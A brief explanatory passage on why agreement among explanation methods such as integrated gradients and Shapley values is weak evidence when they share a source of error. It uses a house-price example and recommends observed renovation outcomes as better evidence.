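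Agreement between several explanation methods is weak evidence if they share a source of error. If three methods each had an independent 20% chance of giving the wrong sign, all three would be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But if the model itself has the wrong sign 20% of the time and all three methods describe it correctly, all three will be wrong about the world 20% of the time. Methods can also agree because their formulas are equivalent in some cases, as integrated gradients and Shapley values are for a linear model with independent features when both use the average row as the baseline. Observed outcomes from houses that gained a bathroom would be better evidence than a third explanation of the same model, provided the analyst accounts for whatever else changed in the renovation.
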